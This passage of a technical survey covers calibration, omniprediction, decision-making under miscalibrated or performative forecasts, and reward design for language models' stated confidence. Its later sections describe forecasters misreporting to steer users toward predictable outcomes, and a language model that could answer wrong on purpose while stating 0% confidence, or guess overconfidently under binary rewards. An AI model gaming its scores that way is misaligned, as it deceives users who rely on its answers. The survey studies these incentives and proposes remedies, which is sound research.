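| Fixed data | Multicalibration | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000,000 |
| Sequential | U-calibration | T^(−1/2) | 4 times | 10,000 |
| Sequential | Low swap regret for every user | T^(−1/2) | 4 times | 10,000 |
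| Sequential | Calibration | between T^(−0.456) and T^(−0.337) | 4.6 to 7.8 times | 24,000 to 860,000 |
| Sequential | Multicalibration | T^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000,000 |
| Sequential | Omniprediction, all mixable losses | T^(−2/3) | 2.8 times | 1,000 |
| Sequential | Omniprediction, all bounded proper losses | does not shrink | impossible | impossible |

### Why calibration costs more than good decisions

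An average over n cases is typically off by about 1/√n. A developer who searches a large benchmark class also risks picking a rule that was merely lucky on the training data. The best possible error for a single loss function is therefore about √(d/n), where d measures the size of the class. (Formally, d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can split into "protect" and "go without" in every possible way. For linear rules with ten inputs, it is 11.)

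*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* proves that omniprediction needs essentially as much data as training for a single loss, for all bounded proper losses and many others. An earlier method needed about 1/ε^10 cases for a tolerance of ε, which is 10^20 cases when ε is 0.01. Much of the reduction comes from not requiring full calibration. As in decision calibration for users with two actions, prediction errors only have to cancel out on each side of every possible threshold.

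Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that a model that is both calibrated and multiaccurate can't match this rate. Its error shrinks no faster than √(d/n) + n^(−2/5), because the two conditions conflict. To check calibration, the developer needs many cases with the same report, so the model should use few distinct reports. But to be multiaccurate, the model has to track how the outcome varies with the inputs, which can take many distinct reports.

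The proof uses an input with k evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. The chance of rain rises in a straight line with the input, plus a bump of about 1/k² at some values, which the developer doesn't know. If the model gives neighboring values the same report, it misses part of the slope, which leaves a multiaccuracy error of about 1/k². If it gives each value its own report, it is calibrated only if the developer has found the bumps. Detecting a bump takes about k⁴ cases at each value, or k⁵ in total.

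With k = 10, the bumps are about 0.01 high and finding them takes about 100,000 cases. With fewer cases, an error of about 0.01 remains either way. (The constants in the proof are much less dramatic. For k = 10, the error it guarantees is below 0.00002.)

Users would lose little if the model predicted the straight line and ignored the bumps. A user choosing between two actions would choose wrongly only where the line and the true chance fall on opposite sides of their threshold, which happens at no more than one of the ten values. Their regret there is at most 0.01, so their average regret over the ten values is at most 0.001.

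The gap between the two goals' data requirements also closes as the benchmark class grows. For an error of 0.01, the two terms in Gibbs and Tibshirani's bound are equal at d = 10, and √(d/n) is the larger term when d is higher. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) reviews results showing that about 1/ε³ + d/ε² cases are enough for multicalibration. At the same error, those terms are equal at d = 100. For a class with thousands of dimensions, computation is a bigger obstacle than data.

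### The cost of computation

The method behind that multicalibration figure goes through every rule in the benchmark class, or in a representative list, one at a time. This is infeasible for a class as large as all small decision trees. More practical algorithms call a search routine that finds the rule that best fits a weighted set of training cases.

Okoroafor gives an algorithm of this kind that needs about d/ε³ cases, whereas earlier ones needed at least 1/ε⁷. Okoroafor also proves that, over a wide range of d, no algorithm that relies on a reasonable number of searches can use much less data. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the algorithm needs about a billion cases, compared with 11 million for going through the whole class. Its guarantee also allows the number of searches to grow as d/ε⁶, which is 10^15 in this example and more than anyone could run. Theorists still call the algorithm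 efficient because its computation grows only polynomially.

Checking a finished model can be harder than training one. Okoroafor proves that accurately estimating a model's multicalibration error is NP-hard for some classes, even ones where the search routine is fast. This means no fast method is known, and most researchers believe none exists. A hospital that buys a risk model with 100 possible reports could still use a fast method to estimate the error to within a factor of about ten, plus a small sampling error.

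Omniprediction has a similar difficulty, because even finding the linear rule with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* gives an efficient method that avoids this difficulty for the convex losses used in linear and logistic regression and needs about 1/ε² cases. The difficulty remains for users with sharp thresholds.

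### Forecasting one day at a time

Sequential guarantees usually limit the total error over T forecasts, so a total of √T means an average of 1/√T. Kleinberg and colleagues' forecaster keeps U-calibration error to about √T. Hu and Wu achieve almost the same rate, √(T log T), for calibration decision loss. This keeps swap regret low for every user with bounded losses, regardless of how many actions they have.

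Full calibration is harder. A simple strategy is to round each of T forecasts to one of m values. Rounding adds up to about T/m to the total error. Each value is used for about T/m forecasts, and chance variation in their outcomes adds about √(T/m) to the error, or about √(mT) over all m values. The two errors are equal when m is T^(1/3), which makes the total about T^(2/3). For a million forecasts, that means 100 values and an error of about 10,000 from each source.

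Foster and Vohra reached the T^(2/3) rate in 1998, and nobody improved on it until Dagan and colleagues (2024) did in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*. They didn't specify the size of the improvement. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit figure, T^0.66294, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*. Their proof shows that a suitable forecaster exists but doesn't provide a fast way to compute its forecasts. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) provides a fast method, but doesn't specify how much it improves on T^(2/3).

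These methods use later forecasts to offset errors in earlier ones. Suppose it has rained on more than 60% of the days when the forecaster reported 0.6. On a day when the chance of rain is 0.5, the forecaster can report 0.6 anyway, which tends to bring that percentage closer to 60%. This improves calibration, but that day's report misleads users with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.6.

Qiao and Valiant proved in 2021 that no forecaster can guarantee a total calibration error below about T^0.528 over T rounds, and Dagan and colleagues raised this bound to T^0.54389. The best achievable exponent is between 0.544 and 0.663, so the lowest calibration error a forecaster can guarantee grows faster with T than the lowest U-calibration error.

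Multicalibration needs even more data. Collina, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* that its total error over T predictions must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), even with only three groups that don't overlap. Their result allows group membership to depend on the model's prediction as well as on the inputs.

Under smooth calibration, which treats nearby reports as nearly the same, a forecaster can keep its total error over T days to order √T. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) proves that no forecaster can do better. The proof sets the chance of rain above 0.5 whenever it has rained more than forecast so far, and below 0.5 whenever it has rained less. To offset past errors, the forecaster then has to report too high a chance when the chance is already above 0.5 and too low a chance when it is below, which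 is itself a calibration error. Random coin tosses wouldn't prove the bound, because the forecaster could offset past errors with slightly biased reports and keep the total tiny.

### What is impossible, and what is cheap

U-calibration compares a forecaster only with constant forecasts, while sequential omniprediction also allows benchmarks that use inputs. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, October 2026) proves that no forecaster can keep regret against such benchmarks low for all bounded proper losses. Even with two benchmarks, one that reports the input x and one that reports x + 0.25, every forecaster has expected regret of at least T/12 for some loss and some sequence of T days.

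In the argument, a coin toss decides each day whether it rains. The first day's x is 0.35, the middle of the range from 0.3 to 0.4. If it rains, all later values of x come from the lower half of the range, and if it stays dry, they come from the upper half. Each later day's x is the middle of the remaining range, which is then halved by the same rule. At the end, some threshold c lies below x on every wet day and above x on every dry day. A user with threshold c who follows the first benchmark never makes a mistake, and neither does a user with threshold c + 0.25 who follows the second.

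A single forecaster can't serve both of these users. If the report is above 0.4, the first user protects and loses at least 0.3 if the day is dry. If the report is 0.55 or less, the second user doesn't protect and loses at least 0.35 if it rains. Every report falls in at least one of these ranges, and the forecaster can't learn anything about the weather from the coin toss. The two users therefore lose at least 0.15 a day between them on average, so one of them loses at least 0.075 a day on average, however long the game lasts.

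This doesn't affect the fixed-data guarantee, because nobody in that setting can choose a new case's inputs in response to earlier outcomes. A total regret of about √T is also possible if the benchmarks can give only a limited number of different reports. Liu and colleagues consider this restriction unnatural, but benchmarks that report whole percentages would meet it.

The news is better for mixable losses. A loss is mixable if, for some positive β, any random mixture of reports P can be replaced by a single report p such that

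$$e^{-\beta \ell(p,y)}\ge \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta \ell(P,y)}\big]\quad\text{for both outcomes } y.$$

If a loss is mixable, a forecaster can merge several forecasts into one without losing much, whatever happens. The Brier score is mixable with β = 2 and log loss with β = 1. The loss of a user with a single threshold is not mixable, because it jumps at that threshold. Proper losses that change gradually with the report are mixable, and in the earlier formulas these are averages over users with widely spread thresholds. The guarantee is therefore better for the average loss of many such users than for the loss of any one of them.

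Liu and colleagues give one forecaster whose regret for every mixable proper loss is at most about T^(1/3), multiplied by 1/β and a factor that depends on the number of benchmarks. Its regret doesn't grow with T for the Brier score and log loss. They also prove that T^(1/3) is the best possible rate for the whole family of losses.

The proof of the lower bound chooses the loss after the outcomes are known. For example, a million days can be divided into 100 periods, each with its own chance of rain. One benchmark forecasts slightly above that chance and the other slightly below it, and in each period one of them does better by chance. A loss that puts extra weight on thresholds near the chances of rain in the periods where the high benchmark did better favors that benchmark, and another loss favors the low one in the same way. The forecaster can't know in advance which of these losses will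 matter. Each period adds a roughly constant amount of regret, and only about T^(1/3) periods fit into T days before their ranges of thresholds overlap.

### More than two outcomes

With a yes/no outcome, a report is a point on a line, and a user with three actions divides the line at two points. That user's loss is equivalent to the combined losses of two users with two actions each, so algorithms only need to handle thresholds.

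When there are three possible outcomes, a predicted probability distribution is a point in a triangle. For a user with two actions, a straight line separates the predictions for which each action is best. For a doctor choosing between three treatments, each suited to one of three diseases, the triangle divides into three regions whose boundaries form a Y. No combination of two-action users can produce this pattern, because their boundaries run all the way across the triangle, while the arms of the Y end where they meet inside it. Users with more actions create more complicated patterns.

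The number of cases needed to serve every user can therefore rise steeply. The table gives approximate numbers for an error of 0.01, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Number of classes | U-calibration | Omniprediction through calibration and multiaccuracy | Omniprediction with linear scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30,000 | 10^8 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 10^12 | 10^8 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10^22 | 10^18 |

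The U-calibration column comes from *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond*, which proves that the best possible total error for K classes over T rounds is about √(KT). This error grows mildly with K, but it is measured only against constant forecasts. The guarantee also bounds each user's expected regret separately, so in any one run some user's regret may exceed the bound.

The method in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability*, shown in the next column, needs about ε^−(K+1) cases for linear benchmarks. An earlier method needed roughly the fourth power of that number. The requirements of any method that relies on calibration and multiaccuracy grow exponentially with the number of classes, so avoiding that growth would take a different approach.

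The last column comes from *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (November 2026) and covers a narrower family of smooth losses. For yes/no outcomes, the paper proves that some model with one linear score (a weighted sum of the inputs) does as well as the best linear benchmark for every loss in this family. The model converts the score to a probability with a curve that never falls. An earlier efficient method combined about 1/ε² such models, or 10,000 for a tolerance of ε = 0.01. For K classes, K − 1 scores are enough, or one per input if there are fewer than K − 1 inputs. In the worst case, fewer scores are not enough.

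The theorem covers convex losses like those used in logistic regression. It doesn't contradict the earlier example, in which two users needed boundaries with different slopes, because those users had sharp thresholds, which the theorem doesn't cover. The paper also gives no training method that is fast in general.

Achieving low swap regret now requires less data and computation too. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, June 2026) gives a forecaster for three possible outcomes that guarantees every user with k actions a total swap regret of about √(kT) over T rounds. This is nearly what a user could achieve with a learning algorithm tailored to their own losses. The previous bound was kT^(5/8), from an algorithm whose running time grew exponentially.

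The reports that lead a user to choose a given action form a polygon, and the polygons for a user with k actions split into a number of triangles proportional to k. The forecaster therefore only has to make its errors cancel within every possible triangle. This gives the improvement because there are far fewer possible triangles than polygons. The guaranteed running time per forecast is still a polynomial in T⁸, so the method is far from practical.

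For outcomes with d dimensions, Rivkin and colleagues achieve a total of about d√(kT), but their method takes much longer to run and requires a known limit on the number of actions. They also show that removing the dependence on k would imply a breakthrough on calibration, so that dependence is probably unavoidable.

These results assume that a user's loss is linear in the quantities being forecast, which rules out a risk-averse investor with several assets. Lu, Roth and Shi (2025) allow such users in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*. Their general bounds grow exponentially with the number of quantities, but they give better bounds for several utility functions common in economics.

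### Three algorithms on simulated and retail data

Gibbs and Tibshirani tested whether the theoretical differences show up in practice. They compared three methods: repairing calibration and multiaccuracy, playing the game against the users who are losing most, and merging predictors. All three used the same benchmark predictors, one for each threshold. The researchers measured error as the largest regret at any threshold, relative to that threshold's benchmark.

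The first test used the earlier example with three input values. Gibbs and Tibshirani fitted the benchmarks to 500 cases, then trained each method on 40 random samples of each size and tested it on 2,000 new cases. They used either 16 thresholds or a number that grew with the square root of the sample size. The repair method had the largest error at every sample size. The game had a smaller error than merging on small samples, and their errors were almost identical on large ones.

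The second test used sales data for ten Walmart stores from the M5 forecasting competition. The task was to predict whether a store would sell at least one unit of a product on a given day. The benchmarks came from 43 of the top 50 competitors. Gibbs and Tibshirani picked the best competitor for each threshold using 500 product-store pairs from day 7, trained the three methods on data from day 14, and tested them on day 21. They repeated this for 20 random training samples.

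The repair method again did worst, behind even the best single competitor, which had no guarantee. With 16 thresholds, the game's error was close to zero after only 25 training cases. That is too few to learn much from, and Gibbs and Tibshirani attribute the result to the game's equal starting weights, which happened to combine the competitors well. Merging needed more data to match the game's error.

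These comparisons use each method's best-performing settings, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. This matters most for the game, which needs a carefully chosen learning rate. Merging worked best with its only adjustable setting at zero, so it may be the easier choice in practice. The repair method's theory calls for fresh data at every step, but these comparisons reused data because fresh data would have left only a handful of cases for each correction.

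There is little empirical evidence beyond Kim and colleagues' test on COVID-19 forecasts. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* and the paper by Liu and colleagues are entirely theoretical, and Hansen and colleagues measured calibration and accuracy rather than users' regret. A developer choosing a method for a large neural network therefore has to rely mostly on theoretical rates that omit constants.

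## Should a user take the report at face value?

Most guarantees for calibrated models and omnipredictors assume that users choose the action that would be best if the report were true. Doing so can be a mistake if the model is only weakly calibrated, the user has far more at stake than the guarantee allows for, or the report itself changes the outcome.

### A cautious rule for weak calibration

A user who knows only that a model passes certain calibration tests can't be sure what a report of 30% means. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, work out what a cautious user should do. Let q(v) be the actual frequency of rain after a report of v, which the user doesn't know. Each calibration test is a function h of the report, and a model passes it if

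$$\mathbb{E}[h(v)\,(q(v)-v)]=0.$$

The set of possible realities contains every q that satisfies this equation for all the tests the model passes. Full calibration leaves only q(v) = v in the set, while any q is possible if there are no tests. Under the cautious rule, the user chooses an action for each report to minimize their average loss under the worst q in the set.

Suppose a model reports 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 equally often, and the user can pay 0.5 for protection or risk losing 1.

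| What the user knows about the model | Cautious rule | Worst average loss under the cautious rule | Worst average loss from trusting the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | always protect | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Its reports are right on average | never protect | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| It is decision calibrated for this user | trust the report | 0.35 | 0.35 |

In the second row, the average report is 0.45, so it rains on 45% of days and never protecting gives an average loss of exactly 0.45. Trusting the report could give an average loss of 0.70, because it might rain on 90% of the days with the two low reports and on none of the other days.

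In the third row, the reports are right on average on each side of the user's threshold, so it rains on 20% of the days with low reports and 70% of the days with high ones. A user who trusts the reports goes unprotected on the low-report half of the days and takes protection on the other half. The resulting loss is 0.35, however the rain is divided within each half. No other rule can guarantee a lower loss, because it might rain on exactly 20% of days after each low report and 70% after each high one, in which case 0.35 is the lowest loss possible.

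Kiyani and colleagues' main theorem extends this argument to any finite number of actions, for users who care about their average loss. Once a model is decision calibrated for a user, trusting the report is already the cautious choice. This remains true if the model passes further tests, so several users can trust the same model if it passes the tests for each of them.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that trusting the report gives the lowest possible loss. As in Foster and Hart's earlier example, some reports may be badly wrong while the errors cancel out. But a user who doesn't know which reports are wrong could lose more by guessing.

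For other sets of tests, let V(p) be the user's expected loss from the best action when the true probability is p. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the worst possible reality has the form

$$q^*(v)\in\arg\max_{0\le p\le 1}\Big\{V(p)-p\sum_i \lambda_i h_i(v)\Big\}.$$

The λs are numbers that make q\* pass all the tests, and they are the same for every report. The cautious user best responds to the tilted belief q\*(v) instead of v, taking some care when actions tie.

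If a model is calibrated only within bins, for example, the tilted belief is the average report in the bin. Suppose the reports from 0.2 to 0.3 form one bin and average 0.27. A user with a threshold of 0.25 should protect even when the report is 0.21. This user's decision doesn't change in the other bins, because all the reports in each lie on the same side of the threshold.

One test is whether a model's errors are uncorrelated with its reports, and many models pass it without special effort. A neural network passes if its last layer is linear and its training has fully minimized squared error, because otherwise rescaling that layer would have lowered the error. Kiyani and colleagues used this test alone to derive cautious rules for choosing how much capacity a bike-sharing service should provide and how much to invest in Californian housing.

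They compared the rules on ordinary test data and on two artificial shifts in the outcomes. The report still passes the calibration test under both shifts, but one does as much harm as possible to users who trust the report, and the other to users who follow the cautious rule. The table gives average utility, so higher is better.

| Test data | Bikes, trusting | Bikes, cautious | Housing, trusting | Housing, cautious |
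|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Shift against the cautious rule | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Shift against trusting | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

When nothing changed, the cautious rule lowered utility by 2% on the bike data and 4% on the housing data, compared with trusting the report. Under the shift designed to hurt trusting users, it raised utility by 5% and 7%, and it did slightly better even under the shift designed to hurt cautious users. However, these shifts were calculated as worst cases. A real change in the housing market might also make the predictions fail the calibration test, and the cautious rule would then guarantee nothing.

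### Prediction sets for risk-averse users

Some users would accept a worse average result to make very bad results rarer. They might prefer a prediction set, which is a list of outcomes that includes the true one in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 98%. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, recommend finding each action's worst result over the outcomes in the set, then taking the action whose worst result is best. They tested this rule on chest X-rays with the following utilities.

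| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose a model gives a patient a 70% chance of being normal and a 30% chance of having COVID-19. The best response is no action, which has an expected utility of 7, compared with 5.2 for more tests. But if the prediction set contains both conditions, the lowest possible utility is 0 with no action and 4 with more tests, so the doctor should order the tests.

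Kiyani and colleagues consider users who want a guaranteed minimum utility for each patient, which must hold for 98% of patients and be as high as possible on average. They prove that a well-designed prediction set gives these users all the information they need. Their method leaves unlikely conditions out of the sets where this raises the guaranteed utility most, and uses held-out cases to adjust a single number until the sets contain the true condition often enough.

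In the X-ray test, a user who best responded to a decision-calibrated model took no action for more than 60% of COVID-19 patients. With 98% prediction sets, this share fell below 10%, and average utility fell by less than 5%. In a second test, on movie recommendations, 95% sets led to 75% fewer recommendations of movies the viewer had rated 1 or 2, but average utility fell by 15%.

The X-ray result partly reflects the utilities the researchers chose. If a patient is either normal or has COVID-19, no action is best under these utilities whenever the chance of COVID-19 is below 43%. A clinic that considers a missed case far worse could set its utility at −100, and no action would then be best only below about 5%. Prediction sets make more sense for users who care about how often bad results happen, not just about the average result.

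Prediction sets also have to be designed for one user's utilities. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether a single model can serve many risk-averse users at once. The 98% guarantee is an average over all patients, so it may not hold for those with COVID-19. A prediction set can also be less cautious than a best response, because a 98% set may leave out an outcome with a 0.5% chance, however terrible it is.

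### When one outcome is a disaster

Guarantees for users who best respond to predictions usually assume that losses lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000,000 and a precaution that prevents it costs 1,000, so the user takes the precaution when the predicted probability of disaster is above 0.001. To use a guarantee with an error bound of 0.01, this user has to divide all losses by 1,000,000. In the original units, the bound allows an average regret of 10,000 per decision, ten times the cost of always taking the precaution.

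A model can have a nearly optimal Brier score and still cause a user large losses. If it reports no risk when the true risk is 1%, its expected Brier score is only 0.0001 worse than if it had reported 1%, but the user skips the precaution and loses 10,000 on average.

The cautious rule has the same weakness. Kiyani and colleagues prove that trusting an approximately decision-calibrated model is close to the best cautious choice. The shortfall is at most the number of actions times the calibration error times the most that the outcome can change the user's utility. With two actions and a calibration error of 0.01, that limit is 20,000 for this user.

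A smaller error bound would help, but it takes a lot of data. Limiting regret to 100, a tenth of the precaution's cost, requires a bound of 0.0001. If error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, the smaller bound takes 10,000 times as much data as a bound of 0.01.

The developer can also train on a score that gives low thresholds more weight, such as log loss, or directly put extra weight on thresholds near 0.001. But no weighting can make up for a lack of disasters in the data. If the risk is 0.1%, then 10,000 cases will contain about ten disasters, and that number will typically vary by about three by chance. Even 3,000 similar cases without a disaster don't prove that the risk is below 0.1%, since a risk of exactly 0.1% would produce such a record 5% of the time. Developers can seek out extra records of disasters, but then they have to correct the reports. If disasters are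 ten times as common relative to other cases in the training data as in reality, developers have to divide the model's odds by ten.

Until there is enough evidence, the user can take the precaution by default and skip it only when the risk is clearly below the threshold. The model can save this user at most 1,000 per decision, so ignoring it costs much less than acting on a false all-clear. The developer can focus on checking cases where the model's report would lead the user to skip the precaution.

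This default works less well if the losses from repeated precautions add up. Taking the precaution 1,000 times causes as much loss as one disaster. Some precautions are also dangerous. Surgery to prevent a cancer, for example, could kill the patient. The user then has no safe default and needs good probabilities for both risks.

### When the report changes the outcome

Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the reported chance of a Covid-19 outbreak is above 50%. An outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this simplified example to show that there may be no correct report, because an outbreak follows any report of 50% or less and never follows a higher one.

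A proper score does not reward a useful report here. If the report p is 0.5 or less, the outbreak happens and the Brier score is (1−p)², which is lowest at p = 0.5, at 0.25. If p is higher, there is no outbreak and the score is p², which is more than 0.25. The report with the best (lowest) score is therefore 50%, which leads to an outbreak. A report of 51% would prevent the outbreak but score slightly worse, at 0.26.

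A forecaster may also have a reason to avoid a correct report when one exists. Suppose a newspaper's forecast affects whether depositors panic, so that a report of p makes the chance of a bank run 0.15 + 0.5p. The only correct report is 0.3, which has an expected Brier score of 0.21. Reporting 0 calms depositors and lowers the chance of a run to 0.15, which gives the forecaster a better expected score of 0.15. A depositor who takes this report at face value would not pay 0.1 for protection, and would have an expected loss of 0.15.

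Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that if reports affect outcomes in a smooth but otherwise random way, the report with the best expected score almost never matches the probabilities that result from it, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. They also simulated 948 cases with five outcomes, using the Brier score. The Euclidean distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

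With only two outcomes, a developer who knows a limit on the report's influence can choose a score that makes this error as small as desired. But such a score weights users' thresholds very unevenly. For example, suppose the outcome's probability moves half as far as the report, and the developer uses the score that Oesterheld and colleagues construct to keep the error below 0.01. Accuracy near 2/3 then counts about 360 times as much as accuracy near 1/2. They prove that any score with errors this small must be similarly uneven, and that with three or more outcomes no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, earlier found the same incentive to manipulate outcomes in a model with two outcomes, and constructed a simple class of scores that removes it in that model.

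Ordinary retraining doesn't create this incentive, because it fits the next report to the outcomes that followed the last one and treats those outcomes as fixed. In the bank example, a first report of 0.8 leads to reports of 0.55, then 0.425, and eventually 0.3. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated gradient descent also leads to correct reports under suitable conditions, and that prediction markets with many small traders produce nearly correct ones. The incentive returns if a developer tries out several models in public and keeps the one with the best score. In the outbreak example, retraining would keep alternating between reports of 0 and 1.

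Even a correct report may not be a good one. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a developer can efficiently find randomized forecasts that satisfy many multicalibration tests, however the outcomes react to the forecasts. But such forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose the chance of a bank run is always exactly what the newspaper reports. Reporting 50% every day and reporting 0% every day are then both perfectly calibrated, but the first leads to a run on half of all days and the second to none.

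### Predicting the outcome under each action

The outbreak forecast becomes useful if it gives a separate probability for each action, which here is 1 without distancing and 0 with it. Both probabilities are correct whatever the government does. Boeken and colleagues show that this works when the forecast can affect the outcome only through the action. If people also stay at home because they read the forecast, there may still be no correct forecast based on government policy alone.

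*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) uses the same idea to extend omnipredictors to outcomes that decisions can change. The model estimates p(x, a), the probability of the outcome for a person with features x if the user takes action a. For example, a school could predict a student's chance of graduating with and without tutoring. Each user calculates their own expected loss for each action and picks the action with the lowest, so the same predictions can serve users who want opposite outcomes.

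The model's predictions must give the right average loss both for every rule in the benchmark class and for the rules that users follow when they best respond to the model. The earlier proof for omnipredictors then carries over, but it still assumes bounded losses, so it doesn't solve the problem of extreme stakes.

Kim and Perdomo's training method needs data from a trial that assigns actions at random. Past records can mislead. For example, schools tend to tutor students who are already struggling, which can make tutoring look harmful. The developer can use one random trial to evaluate many rules, judging each by the students who happened to get the action it recommends. That is half of the students if there are two equally likely actions, and a tenth if there are ten. The number of cases needed grows polynomially with the number of actions and the accuracy required, but only logarithmically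 with the number of benchmark rules and loss functions.

Random data isn't always enough. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of student. With action A, the first kind have a 90% chance of graduating and the second kind 10%, and with action B these chances are swapped. A logistic regression that includes separate effects for the kind of student and the action will predict 50% for everyone, because neither makes a difference on average. If the benchmark class includes the rule that gives each student the better action, Kim and Perdomo's method would test the model's predictions on students whose action matched that rule. The test would show that 90% of them graduate instead of the predicted 50%, and the method would correct the model.

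Many users can't run such a trial. A road authority can't leave icy roads ungritted at random, and a government can't repeat a pandemic. Kim and Perdomo leave learning from ordinary records as an open problem. They also assume that a decision about a person changes only that person's outcome, not who they are or what their features are. Their framework therefore excludes applicants who change their behavior to get a better prediction. It also doesn't fit traffic forecasts well, because a driver's journey time depends on how many others follow the same advice.

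A forecaster who predicts the outcome under each action can also gain by misreporting if the score depends only on the action the user chose. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, one treatment works 50% of the time and another 25%, and the user picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster leads the user to the first treatment and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who reports 20% for the first and 25% for the second leads the user to the worse treatment, but gets a better expected score of about 0.19 because that treatment's results are easier to predict. The user never tries the first treatment, so nobody discovers that its forecast was false.

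Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. The first applies if the user's utility function is known. The forecaster's reward can then be the utility the user actually gets, plus a small proper score for accuracy. This score has to be smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two actions, or the forecaster might still steer the user to a worse action.

The other remedy, which doesn't require the user's utilities, subtracts an estimate of how unpredictable the outcome was, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering users toward predictable outcomes. The estimate needs at least two cases for each action taken. In the treatment example, the honest and dishonest forecasters would then get the same expected score. Honesty scores strictly better only if users try every action at least some of the time.

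## Which score to use when training a language model's stated confidence

A language model can state its confidence that its answer is correct, such as "70%". A user might rely on the answer if that number is above some threshold, and otherwise discard or check it. The threshold might be 50% for a student practicing for a quiz and 99% for a pharmacist checking a dose. A strictly proper score seems natural to train on because the developer doesn't know these thresholds, but it would give a perfect score to a model that deliberately answers wrong and states 0%. A language model can do this because it chooses the answer whose correctness it forecasts, whereas a weather forecaster can't choose the weather.

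### A reward for correct answers alone

Developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model generates several attempts at a question, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. An answer with probability p of being correct therefore has an expected reward of p at any stated confidence, whether 40% or 99%. The reward also encourages guessing, because an answer with a 5% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" gets 0.

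*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares this reward with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on the right answers by minimizing log loss. The paper uses 500 training examples for each task. The table gives percentages for its smallest and largest models, with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

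| Task and model | Accuracy: before | Supervised | Reinforcement | Calibration error: before | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, 1.7B | 67.5 | 68.6 | 73.7 | 29.9 | 7.4 | 24.4 |
| Common sense, 8B | 80.5 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 16.8 | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| Content moderation, 1.7B | 82.2 | 83.7 | 87.8 | 16.2 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| Content moderation, 8B | 81.8 | 88.1 | 88.8 | 17.3 | 3.9 | 10.7 |

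Reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy, but the models stayed overconfident, with confidence close to 100%. Their calibration error fell mainly because they were right more often. Confidence here means the probability the model assigns to the token that names its choice, not a number it writes out.

Yaldiz and colleagues traced the problem to the reasoning that comes before the choice. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that supported a different choice, the model switched to that choice in at least 92% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The final token therefore reflects what the reasoning concluded, not how likely that conclusion is to be true. Even before training, about 95% or more of sampled answers had a probability above 0.99, so reinforcement learning had almost no lower-probability answers to reinforce.

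Written-out confidence shows the same pattern. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the 1-or-0 reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model answered 63% of test questions correctly, and its Brier score and calibration error were both 0.37, the same as if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer.

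### Subtracting a Brier penalty

Damani and colleagues' remedy, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence from the usual reward. Let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward and its expected value are

$$R=y-(q-y)^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[R]=p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of q = p, which gives p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. For example, with honest confidence, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36 on average, while one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns nothing, so even an answer that is unlikely to be correct does better.

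The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The last two columns are averages over six tasks it was not trained on, including mathematics and trivia.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
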